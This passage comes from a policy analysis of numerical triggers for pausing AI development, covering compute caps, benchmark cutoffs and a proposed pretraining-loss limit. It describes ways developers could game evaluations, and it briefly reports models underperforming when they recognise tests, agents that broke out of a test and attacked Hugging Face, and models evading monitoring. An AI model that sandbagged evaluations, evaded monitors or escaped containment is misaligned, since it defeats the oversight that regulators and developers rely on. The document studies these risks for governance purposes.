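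This pace determines how much warning a trigger would give. If a working week is 40 hours and a working month is 160, a halt at one month of work is only two doublings away, or about seven months if the trend holds. At the same pace, the 2.3-fold timing error that ErnestScribbler considered equals more than four months of progress. A treaty body that chose one month as its limit could not be sure to within three months when models had reached it.

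The update also includes open-ended tasks, on which models did worse. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for a trigger aimed at AI systems that do AI research, because choosing what to investigate is part of the job. A model could exceed a one-month limit on programming tasks and still need people to direct it.

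### Lewis's argument that capability has no even scale

Lewis's objection applies to all of these measures. He argues that nobody has an even scale for AI capability, like a thermometer's, on which a rise of one degree always means the same amount of extra heat. A pupil who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at maths than one who gets four, but calling that pupil 50% better would be absurd.

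Lewis traces the problem to two gaps, one between the score and the skill the test is supposed to measure, and one between that skill and what people care about. Rough connections are enough to rank models, but both must be almost exact to measure how much the models differ. The same gain can also matter more in some jobs than in others. For an autopilot, only the last fraction of a per cent may count, whereas in scientific discovery even a low success rate could be transformative.

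He applies the argument to the time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, one version update would have added more capability than the whole earlier history of AI. He suggests instead that the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them, so steady improvement in a model appears as exponential growth in hours.

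Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and reached a related result. For AI, tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

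Lewis acknowledges that time may be the right unit, since employers pay for work by the hour, but answers that the link between time and value is still weak. While the horizon rose from roughly one hour to five, METR's studies of AI's effect on programmers' speed found anything from a 20% loss to a 20% gain. He regards economic data as the least bad summary of AI's overall importance. Such data come too late to trigger a halt, however, because a company can train a dangerous model without selling it.

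A halt trigger can work without an even scale. An exam pass mark works as long as better pupils tend to get higher marks. A treaty limit works the same way, and Lewis accepts that benchmark scores put models roughly in the right order. His argument is a bigger problem for the clauses around the limit. If a treaty requires developers to pause at half the dangerous score to leave a safety margin, nobody knows how large that margin is. A rule that reacts to faster progress also depends on an even scale. Epoch AI, a research group, found an acceleration in 2024 both in its combined index of benchmarks and in METR's horizon. Lewis suspects that at least part of it came from a change in the tests, which had begun to focus on the skills of the newest models.

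### One success or every success

A score also depends on how often the model has to succeed. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions, some with images, for *Humanity's First Exam*, in families of four closely related versions. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a starting question only if it was easy to explain and solve, a failure would look absurd, and at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Scores on the exam therefore understate how well models do on easy questions in general.

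Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and reached 100% when one success in several tries was enough. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related versions, the five averaged 86%. Across all 18 models, the gap between these two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

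The drop is partly arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time and twenty in a row only 54% of the time. A treaty that sets a limit of 90% therefore has to specify how many tries each model gets, because the same model could be above or below the limit depending on that number.

The number of tries a model should get in testing depends on how much a failed attempt sets an attacker back. Someone using AI to find a way into a computer network can often repeat the attempt until it works, so testers should give the model many tries and count the best one. In a laboratory, one piece of bad advice can waste weeks, and an attacker who cannot tell good advice from bad gains less from a model that is right only sometimes. Even then, the trigger should not require consistency, because a model that already has the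 dangerous skill may become reliable with a little more training.

### Matching the reference point to the trigger

| What the trigger should catch | Suitable reference point | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Expert advice on weapons | Average score of specialists working without AI | Freeze the score at a stated date |
| AI that replaces AI researchers | Human working time, plus a comparison with experts on open-ended tasks | Publish who did the timing, and add longer tasks before models reach the limit |
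| Self-copying or a break-in to a protected network | None, because the event itself is the line | Count the best of many tries |
| Warning signs in a half-trained model | Score of an earlier model that passed a full evaluation | Use it to order closer tests, not to declare danger |
| Safety good enough to end a halt | Fixed success rate | Require success on every repeated try |

Comparing AI with human experts is most useful where the danger is that AI could replace them. For weapons, the worry is that AI could give anyone a rare skill, so the line should be set at the level of a typical specialist. For AI research, the comparison should be with staff at AI companies. A company could run thousands of copies of a model that only matched an average engineer, so a line set at the level of the best human researcher would miss a large part of the risk. Scores on open-ended tasks should count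 separately, because a high score on programming cannot make up for poor judgement.

Comparing a model with human experts adds nothing useful when the harm is a definite event. If a model has copied itself to an outside server without permission, it doesn't matter how many human hackers could have done the same. Lewis's objection is also weaker here, because the test checks for the act itself rather than a skill used as a proxy for it.

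Unlike the condition for starting a halt, the condition for ending one should be absolute. Suppose a company wants to resume training and must show that its model stops whenever an operator tells it to. The model should have to stop every time, over many repetitions and reworded instructions. Matching human experts would not be enough, since people sometimes ignore instructions too, and a model with a 97% average would still disobey three orders in every hundred. The treaty also has to state how many repetitions are enough. Even 300 without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that the model disobeys less than about 1% of the time under test conditions.

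## How do numerical thresholds get gamed or go out of date?

After a treaty body chooses a test and a cutoff, the cutoff has to remain useful for years. During that time, developers may look for ways to stay below it, new training methods will change what a given amount of computing can achieve, and models may reach the maximum score on the test. These problems need different remedies, although people often attribute all three to Goodhart's law.

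### Goodhart's law and its variants

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways this can happen. In their basic model, a regulator cares about a goal but can observe only a measure of it, so it permits whatever falls on the right side of a cutoff.

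In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the measure equals the goal plus random error. Suppose a halt applies above a score of 75, and two models score 74. The test is accurate for one but underrates the other, whose true ability corresponds to 85. Development of both may continue, and the developer will prefer to build on the stronger one. Under a limit, developers will therefore tend to pursue models that the test underrates, even if nobody cheats. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

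In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, a relationship holds only within the range where people observed it. One example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. A benchmark has the same defect when every strong model scores about 90% on it.

In the causal variant, the regulator's own action changes the relationship. For example, someone might pick a site for its wind and then build so many windmills that the wind drops. A compute cap could have a similar effect by giving developers another reason to look for methods that need less computing.

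The adversarial variant involves people with their own aims. In a story that may be a legend, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing further on a measure becomes useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. For a halt trigger, the weak form would be a compute cap that no longer stops anything dangerous. The strong form would be a cap that pushed developers to find methods efficient enough to make small, hidden clusters dangerous.

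### How a developer can stay below a line

Most of the evidence on gaming concerns companies that want high scores to attract customers. A halt trigger gives a developer a reason to want low scores, but much the same techniques work for lowering them.

The best-documented case of gaming is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. The site ranks models by these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests and 243 models, and found that the site let a few large companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate ranking for models that handle images.

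To measure the advantage, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. The difference was due to chance, but four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

Access to the Arena's data also helped raise scores. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena examples in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test of similar requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

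A developer facing a halt could test many versions and report the lowest score. Suppose development must stop at a score of 80%, and a model's true level is 82%, but its score varies from one test to the next with a standard deviation of 3 points. The model would score below 80% on a single test about 25% of the time. If the developer can run ten tests, the chance of at least one score below 80% is about 95%.

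Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. A halt rule would also need to ban withdrawing results, and it would have to specify how to combine them. Counting the highest of ten tests of the same version would be unfair, because a model with a true level of 78% would then cross the 80% threshold about 95% of the time. The average is a better measure for a single version, but if a developer has built several, the highest average should count, because the developer could use the strongest one.

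Weak elicitation is harder to detect than selective reporting because the published score is genuine, even though testers made little effort to draw out the model's abilities. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commentary on Anthropic's 2024 release of that model, inferred that the UK's safety institute had received only shallow access for its tests. By contrast, Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. The commentary warned that users, with far more time and techniques not yet invented, might later draw out abilities the testers had missed. A model can therefore pass a test and exceed the threshold a year later without being changed. Models may also underperform of their own accord if they recognise a test.

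A developer can also move work into stages that the rule does not count. When EU officials drafted the AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of total training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also rely on reinforcement learning, synthetic data (training text that another model writes) and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Regulations often leave the compute used for these methods out of the total.

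A developer could use 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train a large model, have it write training data, and use another 9 × 10^25 to train a second model on that data. If the rule counts each model separately, both stay under a 10^26 FLOP threshold, although the second benefited from nearly twice that amount.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that survives such relabelling, so that a limit can cover all the computing a company uses to make AI more capable. They note that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does, but this would also restrict safety research and access for outsiders. They therefore exclude some kinds of work and accept that the definition will sometimes count harmless projects, which they consider a smaller mistake than missing projects that make AI more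 capable.

They also treat activities that use little computing as negligible. That is reasonable for adding up a company's total, but small experiments can produce methods that make all later computing more valuable. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that developing FlashAttention, which speeds up a core calculation in language models, took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a sixteenth of the amount at which MIRI's draft treaty would require a developer to report a training run.

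### Why a fixed amount of computing buys more each year

The two best-known legal compute thresholds differ by a factor of ten, and neither stops development. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. According to the National Law Review, the law covers any developer that has trained or begun training such a model, with the heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. A California State Assembly analysis describes those duties mainly as disclosure. Large developers must explain how they manage risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but the law sets no standard for doing so.

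Both lines rest on the idea that more computing means more danger. Computing was already an imperfect guide to danger in October 2025, when the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that SB 53's threshold would miss DeepSeek's latest models. The US government's AI testing centre had found those models far more vulnerable to hijacking than similar ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Better algorithms weaken the guide further. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year, which means that a year later a developer needs only a sixth of the computing to reach the same capability. The time it takes for the requirement to fall tenfold is

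log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months.

If the trend continues, 10^24 FLOP will therefore achieve in March 2028 what 10^25 FLOP achieves in December 2026. The estimate is uncertain, and Ho and colleagues describe it as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. This tenfold reduction in compute would take 25 months at a rate of threefold a year and 12 months at tenfold. *My picture of the present in AI*, an informal assessment, attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of overall AI progress to algorithms and the rest to more compute and more spending on data.

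In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of that year's Claude models had taken fewer than 10^26 operations, which showed how far this had already gone. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high. The total includes post-training, so moving work to an uncounted stage does not explain the low figure.

This affects the two legal thresholds differently. Under SB 53, a model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is. Anthropic is probably still covered, because one larger model is enough. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to backslashN that the statement leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have exceeded the threshold. But a competitor that trained only models like most of Anthropic's 2026 releases would have no obligations under the law.

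The EU's threshold may still cover some of these models, because a model can use less than California's 10^26 operations and still exceed the EU's 10^25. Kaplan gave only an upper bound and said many of the models had used considerably less, so it is unclear how many also fall below the EU's threshold. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations today will need only 10^25 in 15 months. The EU's threshold will then be about as easy for capable models to stay under as California's is now. Among the draft treaties, a ceiling of 10^27 would have stopped none of these models, while MIRI's 10^24 would have covered any that used more than a hundredth of California's limit.

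The disclosure worried backslashN for another reason. Plan A, a plan for an international agreement, would make new training methods public, on the assumption that governments would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If dangerous models need less computing than people thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters might be enough to train them. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities require. He guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 had taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that the methods of 2026 had made computing about three times as effective, so matching Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 FLOP. This is a fair point about one model at one date, but his estimate leaves no margin, because the next improvement would put a model of that level below the threshold.

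A fixed compute threshold can also cover more models over time. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, as chips improve and companies spend more. Epoch AI concludes from its own projection that regulators will have to cope with many models or raise the threshold over time. These forecasts depend on outside estimates of training compute, which may be too high if Kaplan's remark applies generally.

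Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A law meant to cover only the few most advanced models has to raise its threshold as the field grows, while a halt meant to prevent a particular dangerous capability has to lower its threshold, because reaching that capability takes less compute every year. Raising the EU's threshold to keep the paperwork manageable would make sense for the AI Act, but it would weaken a halt treaty that copied the new number.

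Thresholds for events can also miss the incidents they are meant to catch. After OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, California said that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Two months later, the state recommended stronger rules, including mandatory independent testing, a power to cap recursive self-improvement and a power to order an immediate shutdown "in an emergency", which is a matter of judgement rather than a numerical threshold (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

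### What happened to the 86% cutoff

A benchmark threshold can go out of date when models reach the top of the test. PauseAI, for example, proposed to stop training any model expected to score above 86% on MMLU. Leading models had already reached that level when PauseAI chose it, and any model near today's frontier, such as Claude Fable 5.2, should easily exceed it.

Models trained with much less compute also exceed the test-score cutoff. DeepSeek reported a score of 88.5% for DeepSeek-V3, whose weights anyone can download. The model has 671 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which puts it below both of PauseAI's other cutoffs. Only the test-score cutoff would have covered it, and that cutoff is meant to cover efficient models like this one.

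But the same cutoff can no longer separate one generation of models from the next. Errors in the questions limit honest scores to about 93%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%, so all progress since then has to fit into fewer than three points. PauseAI could not permit GPT-4.1 and stop much stronger models by raising the cutoff, because even at 91% the result might depend on a handful of disputed questions.

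Tests newer than MMLU have also saturated quickly. Ho and colleagues find that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 on CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can reproduce the results of published research, and had saturated it fifteen months later. METR's time horizon had the same problem until METR added longer tasks, and the title of Kinniment and colleagues' November update describes the relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure". If an international conference reviewed its thresholds once a year, a test like CORE-Bench could go from difficult to useless with only one meeting in between.

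Replacing a worn-out test reopens the argument about where to set the limit, because the new questions need a new cutoff and a developer close to the limit has every reason to argue for a lenient one. The method that Ho and colleagues use could carry the old limit over to the new test. It combines many benchmarks into one scale that describes both how capable each model is and how difficult each test is, which makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. A treaty body could set its limit on this scale and work out the matching score on each new test.

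The translation works only if several models take both the old test and the new one while their scores on the old test still reflect differences in skill. A difference between 91% and 92% on MMLU is almost no evidence of a difference in skill. The body would therefore have to introduce each replacement before the existing test looked broken. The combined scale also averages many abilities, so a halt aimed at one of them, such as virology, would need a scale built from tests of that ability.

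### What defenders of numerical limits can answer

Defenders of compute thresholds accept many of these criticisms. Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter, and want regulators to update the threshold and supplement it with other measures. Used this way, a slightly outdated threshold can let a model go unexamined. The error is more serious when the threshold alone decides whether a halt applies.

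Defenders also argue, as the treaty drafters do, that computing is hard to fake and that regulators can know the amount before a model exists. However, Nesov had estimated that training the Opus 4 models took the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips, and he halved that estimate after Anthropic's disclosure. Outsiders could not distinguish between the two amounts using public evidence. Computing is a reliable measure for an inspector with access to the data centre and its records, but much less reliable for anyone who depends on public estimates.

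Governments could also respond to efficiency gains by lowering the limit on a schedule. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the limit has to fall to a sixth of its previous level each year to keep the same capability out of reach. The table starts from MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP and uses MIRI's estimate of how fast 16 H100s can train, since that is the largest cluster people could keep without declaring it.

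| Years after the start | Limit needed to match 10^24 FLOP at the start | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4 months |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 20 days |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^21 | Under 4 days |

A schedule would therefore work well for a year or two. By the third year, a group with sixteen hidden chips could break the limit in less than a week, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller clusters. The schedule would last longer if efficiency improved more slowly during a halt. That is plausible, because a halt would make large experiments illegal, and Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If efficiency tripled each year, sixteen chips would still need almost four weeks to reach the limit in the third year. But FlashAttention needed so little computing that a cap on training runs would not have prevented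 it, so a treaty also has to restrict research, as MIRI's does, or plan for the limit to stop working.

The usual defence for capability tests is to keep the questions hidden and change them regularly. This makes it harder for a developer to train on the answers, which is what helped the model in Singh and colleagues' experiment. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines organisations that hide some or all of their evaluation process, including Scale AI, which writes its own private tests. Outsiders can't check hidden questions and have to trust the evaluator, which is a serious problem if the evaluator also does business with the companies it tests. Constantly changing the questions doesn't fully prevent gaming. Chatbot Arena gets new requests from its visitors every day, but models can still adapt to the kinds of request and styles of answer that those visitors like.

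Keeping test questions secret is less effective against a developer that wants its model to fail the test. The developer can train the model to do badly on virology in general without knowing the exact questions. If that training removes the knowledge, the model is safer and the trigger has worked, but if it only hides the knowledge, someone with the weights may recover it with a little further training. Testers can check for this by doing the extra training before they measure the model, but the developer must then give them far more than a connection to the finished product.

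Using several numbers gives some protection against all of these failures. A developer has to stay below all three of PauseAI's conditions, and the tricks that lower a count of operations do not lower a test score. DeepSeek-V3 shows how a second measure can detect what the first one misses. However, each added condition also covers more harmless models, and each number needs its own upkeep, because any one of them can drift or saturate while the others still work.

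## Could AI companies agree on one number as a limit?

A cap on FLOP weakens as training becomes more efficient, because it limits the computation used in training rather than the result. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies instead limit the pretraining loss of their base models, which is a result of training. Anthropic replied within two weeks with its own loss curve and several reasons why such a limit would not be enough.

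### From a call for pacing to a proposed limit

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had started the discussion in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its next generation. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

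Amodei wanted every frontier company to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek a global understanding. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and that some kinds of agreement between companies would need government support for legal reasons.

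Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. He doubted that the industry should regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. His concern about Anthropic's lead applies more to a rule that slows every company equally, which would preserve that lead, than to a common ceiling, which would stop the leader first and let its rivals catch up.

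*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal of 22 November for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross these limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone was a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss, reached about 0.68 to 0.7. He did not know what those capabilities would be and thought that developers might not be testing for them. He also expected current methods of checking a model's behaviour to work less well as models improved, and models to recognise tests more often.

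The window from 0.68 to 0.7 is a forecast of where new capabilities will appear. Pachocki did not propose it as the limit, so the companies would still have to choose a cutoff, presumably one that a model reaches before the window. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), he told MIT Technology Review in an interview published on 7 December that "we must establish a stopping point".

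### What log-perplexity measures

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Log-perplexity is the average penalty for the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln q_N]

N is the number of tokens in the test text, and q₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, q₂ to the second, and so on. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 80%, 50% and 25%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to −2.30, so the log-perplexity is 2.30 divided by 3, or 0.77. If the model had given every token a probability of 100%, the log-perplexity would be zero.

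OpenAI has tracked the score since at least 2019, and since GPT-3.5 has measured it on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, according to The Rupture Brief, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical (geometric mean) probability that the models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. At 0.69, in the middle of Pachocki's window, it would be 50%. Because so much progress fits into a small range of scores, a limit would have to be accurate to about the second decimal place.

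Loss has advantages as a basis for a limit over the measures that earlier proposals used. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz preferred loss to computing power because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A loss limit of 0.70, for example, would still apply to a model that reached it with a tenth of the usual FLOP.

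But a loss limit lacks the outside visibility that made compute limits attractive. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators can follow pretraining by tracking chips and energy. Nobody outside a company can see its loss unless the company reports it or lets an outsider measure it.

Loss is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the less accurate of two models can have the lower loss, because loss falls as a model becomes more confident in its correct answers. For example, a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 60% on each of ten yes-or-no questions gets them all right and has a loss of 0.51. Another model that gives the correct answer a probability of 95% on nine questions and 5% on the last gets one wrong, but its loss is only 0.35.

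### METR's reading of OpenAI's curve

OpenAI published the scores of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to these scores. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

At the slower rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70, the start of Pachocki's window, would take 2.7 years. At the faster rate, it would take less than five months, and reaching 0.68 would take about six weeks more. If the faster rate holds, the companies have months to agree on a cutoff, a test and a milestone.

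The steeper line covers less than a year of models, so it is much less certain than the flatter one. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the bend came from the way it was measured, that OpenAI admits its test set is small, and that the scores may not be corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. Ord also objected that newer models train more on code, which would improve their scores on a test made of code. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artefact. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested the concern about code on open-weight models and found that using web pages or other text instead of code made little difference to his results.

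### One text, two token counts

On the day of Pachocki's post, Davidmanheim raised a problem with comparing companies. Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, so the average prediction error per token is lower even if two models predict the text equally well.

Suppose both companies test a model on the same passage of 400 characters:

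| | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss | Loss per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 100 | 0.70 | 70 | 0.175 |
| Company B | 140 | 0.50 | 70 | 0.175 |

The models predict the passage equally well, since the total loss is 70 for both. But under a limit of 0.68 per token, Company A may continue while Company B is already far past it. Company B could also evade the limit by switching to longer tokens. If it cut the passage into 80 of them, its loss per token would rise to 0.875 without any change in how well the model predicts text.

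Companies can solve this by dividing the total by the number of characters in the text, or by the number of bytes used to store it. Neither number depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts up the text. On this passage, Company A's limit of 0.68 per token corresponds to 0.17 per character, and both models are just short of it. OpenAI employees replied to Davidmanheim that such an adjustment was easy and that Pachocki had not yet made a specific proposal.

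The adjustment works only if both companies use the same text. Each currently measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily put together a shared test set. The text would have to be new, because a model that has trained on the test set predicts it too well. Ivanov used only material from after the newest model's training data ended. But a new set may be easier or harder to predict than the last one, so a treaty body or standards group would need to run an old, unchanged model on both sets to convert the limit from one to the other.

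If the companies never agree on a shared test, they could still limit how fast each company's loss falls. A drop from 70 to 63 is 10% whichever tokenizer a company uses, so percentage changes are comparable as long as each company keeps using the same tokenizer and test. Such a rule would preserve the gaps between companies, which should worry Karpf.

### Three ways around a loss limit

The most obvious objection is that a limit on pretraining doesn't restrict post-training. Ivanov tried to measure how much this matters by estimating how reasoning models' scores on a combined capability index depended on their release date and the loss of their base model. He used 19 models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At the same base-model loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year with release date. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at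 a fixed loss was 52% as fast, with a plausible range from 35% to 75%.

Ivanov writes that if that holds for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, but he is unsure that it does. The estimate comes from a period when developers could improve both stages. A company that could no longer improve its base models would move people and chips into post-training, so the 52% may be too low for a world with a cap. Larsen and colleagues, who work on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, think it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human, which could then build stronger systems despite the cap.

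A company can also worsen its number on purpose. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it gives a probability of zero to any token containing a Z, so a single such token in the test makes its loss infinite. An auditor would notice that, but the company could do the same thing less noticeably by training the model to give those tokens a probability of one in a million. If they make up 1% of the test, each has a loss of 13.8 and together they contribute about 0.14 to the average, so the company would report a loss of 0.78 for a model whose true loss is 0.65.

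Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data and try to recover hidden ability with further training. They admit that some cases would be unclear, such as when a company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once or to use data that happens to raise its loss. In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues it must be easy to raise perplexity with only trivial harm to useful abilities. Davidmanheim replies that most other plausible metrics are easier to game than a base model's loss, though he agrees deliberate sabotage on a known test would be simple.

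The last way around the cap takes longer. Researchers can keep finding better training methods without using them in a large run. As these methods build up, a company that breaks the agreement, or a rival that steals them, can jump ahead quickly. Forecasters call this an overhang. Stein-Perlman considers it a reason to limit research itself rather than the models it produces. Larsen and colleagues reply that nearly every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, and that delay is worth having unless the later burst does more harm than the extra time does good. They add that Pachocki's version lets somewhat less progress build up than a cap on all capabilities would, because developers can still use what they learn about post-training.

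Larsen and colleagues conclude that a loss limit would help if a reasonable third party judged compliance, and that companies could add other limits later. This seems right, but each new limit would require a new agreement, and a company whose advantage lies in post-training would have little reason to sign the next one.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's answer came on 4 December. Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's disclosure, published Anthropic's curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. As a limit he saw three drawbacks, which largely match the critics' objections. His strongest evidence is a comparison of OpenAI's models, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, sets out as follows:

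| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

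Kaplan also argued that a company could shift the number by changing how it sets up training or formats the test, according to oaoage. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that he thought a company would lose almost nothing by doing this, because its model would be no weaker.

His remaining drawback is that companies that can't improve pretraining will do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". A model trained this way learns whatever earns a high score, including things its developers did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this, 凤凰网 reports, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A loss limit could therefore make the next model more likely to misbehave, which goes further than the critics' point that post-training is unrestricted. But this is a reason to limit both stages,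 not to leave pretraining unlimited.

Kaplan proposes tracking three things besides loss: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last is closest to his concern, because he says companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index as an alternative number

For overall capability, Kaplan relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The public index combines nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. It builds on the method with which Ho and colleagues put models and tests on one scale. In the usual form of such a model,

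expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

where c is the capability of the AI model, d is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50%.

The index captures progress that loss misses. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the index began rising almost twice as fast in 2024. The change came at about the time reasoning models and more reinforcement learning arrived, when OpenAI's loss hardly moved.

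The score would be a less precise limit than it looks. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval spans about five months of progress at the frontier trend Ivanov cites, 16.6 points a year. Lewis's objection to uneven scales applies here too, so a ten-point safety margin could represent different amounts of progress at different parts of the scale.

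There is also no single index to agree on. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and relies mostly on internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. The companies would need to share the benchmarks, just as they would need to share a test text for loss. A developer can also train a model to do badly on tests, so a low index score is no harder to fake than a high loss.

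### Limiting the share of computing

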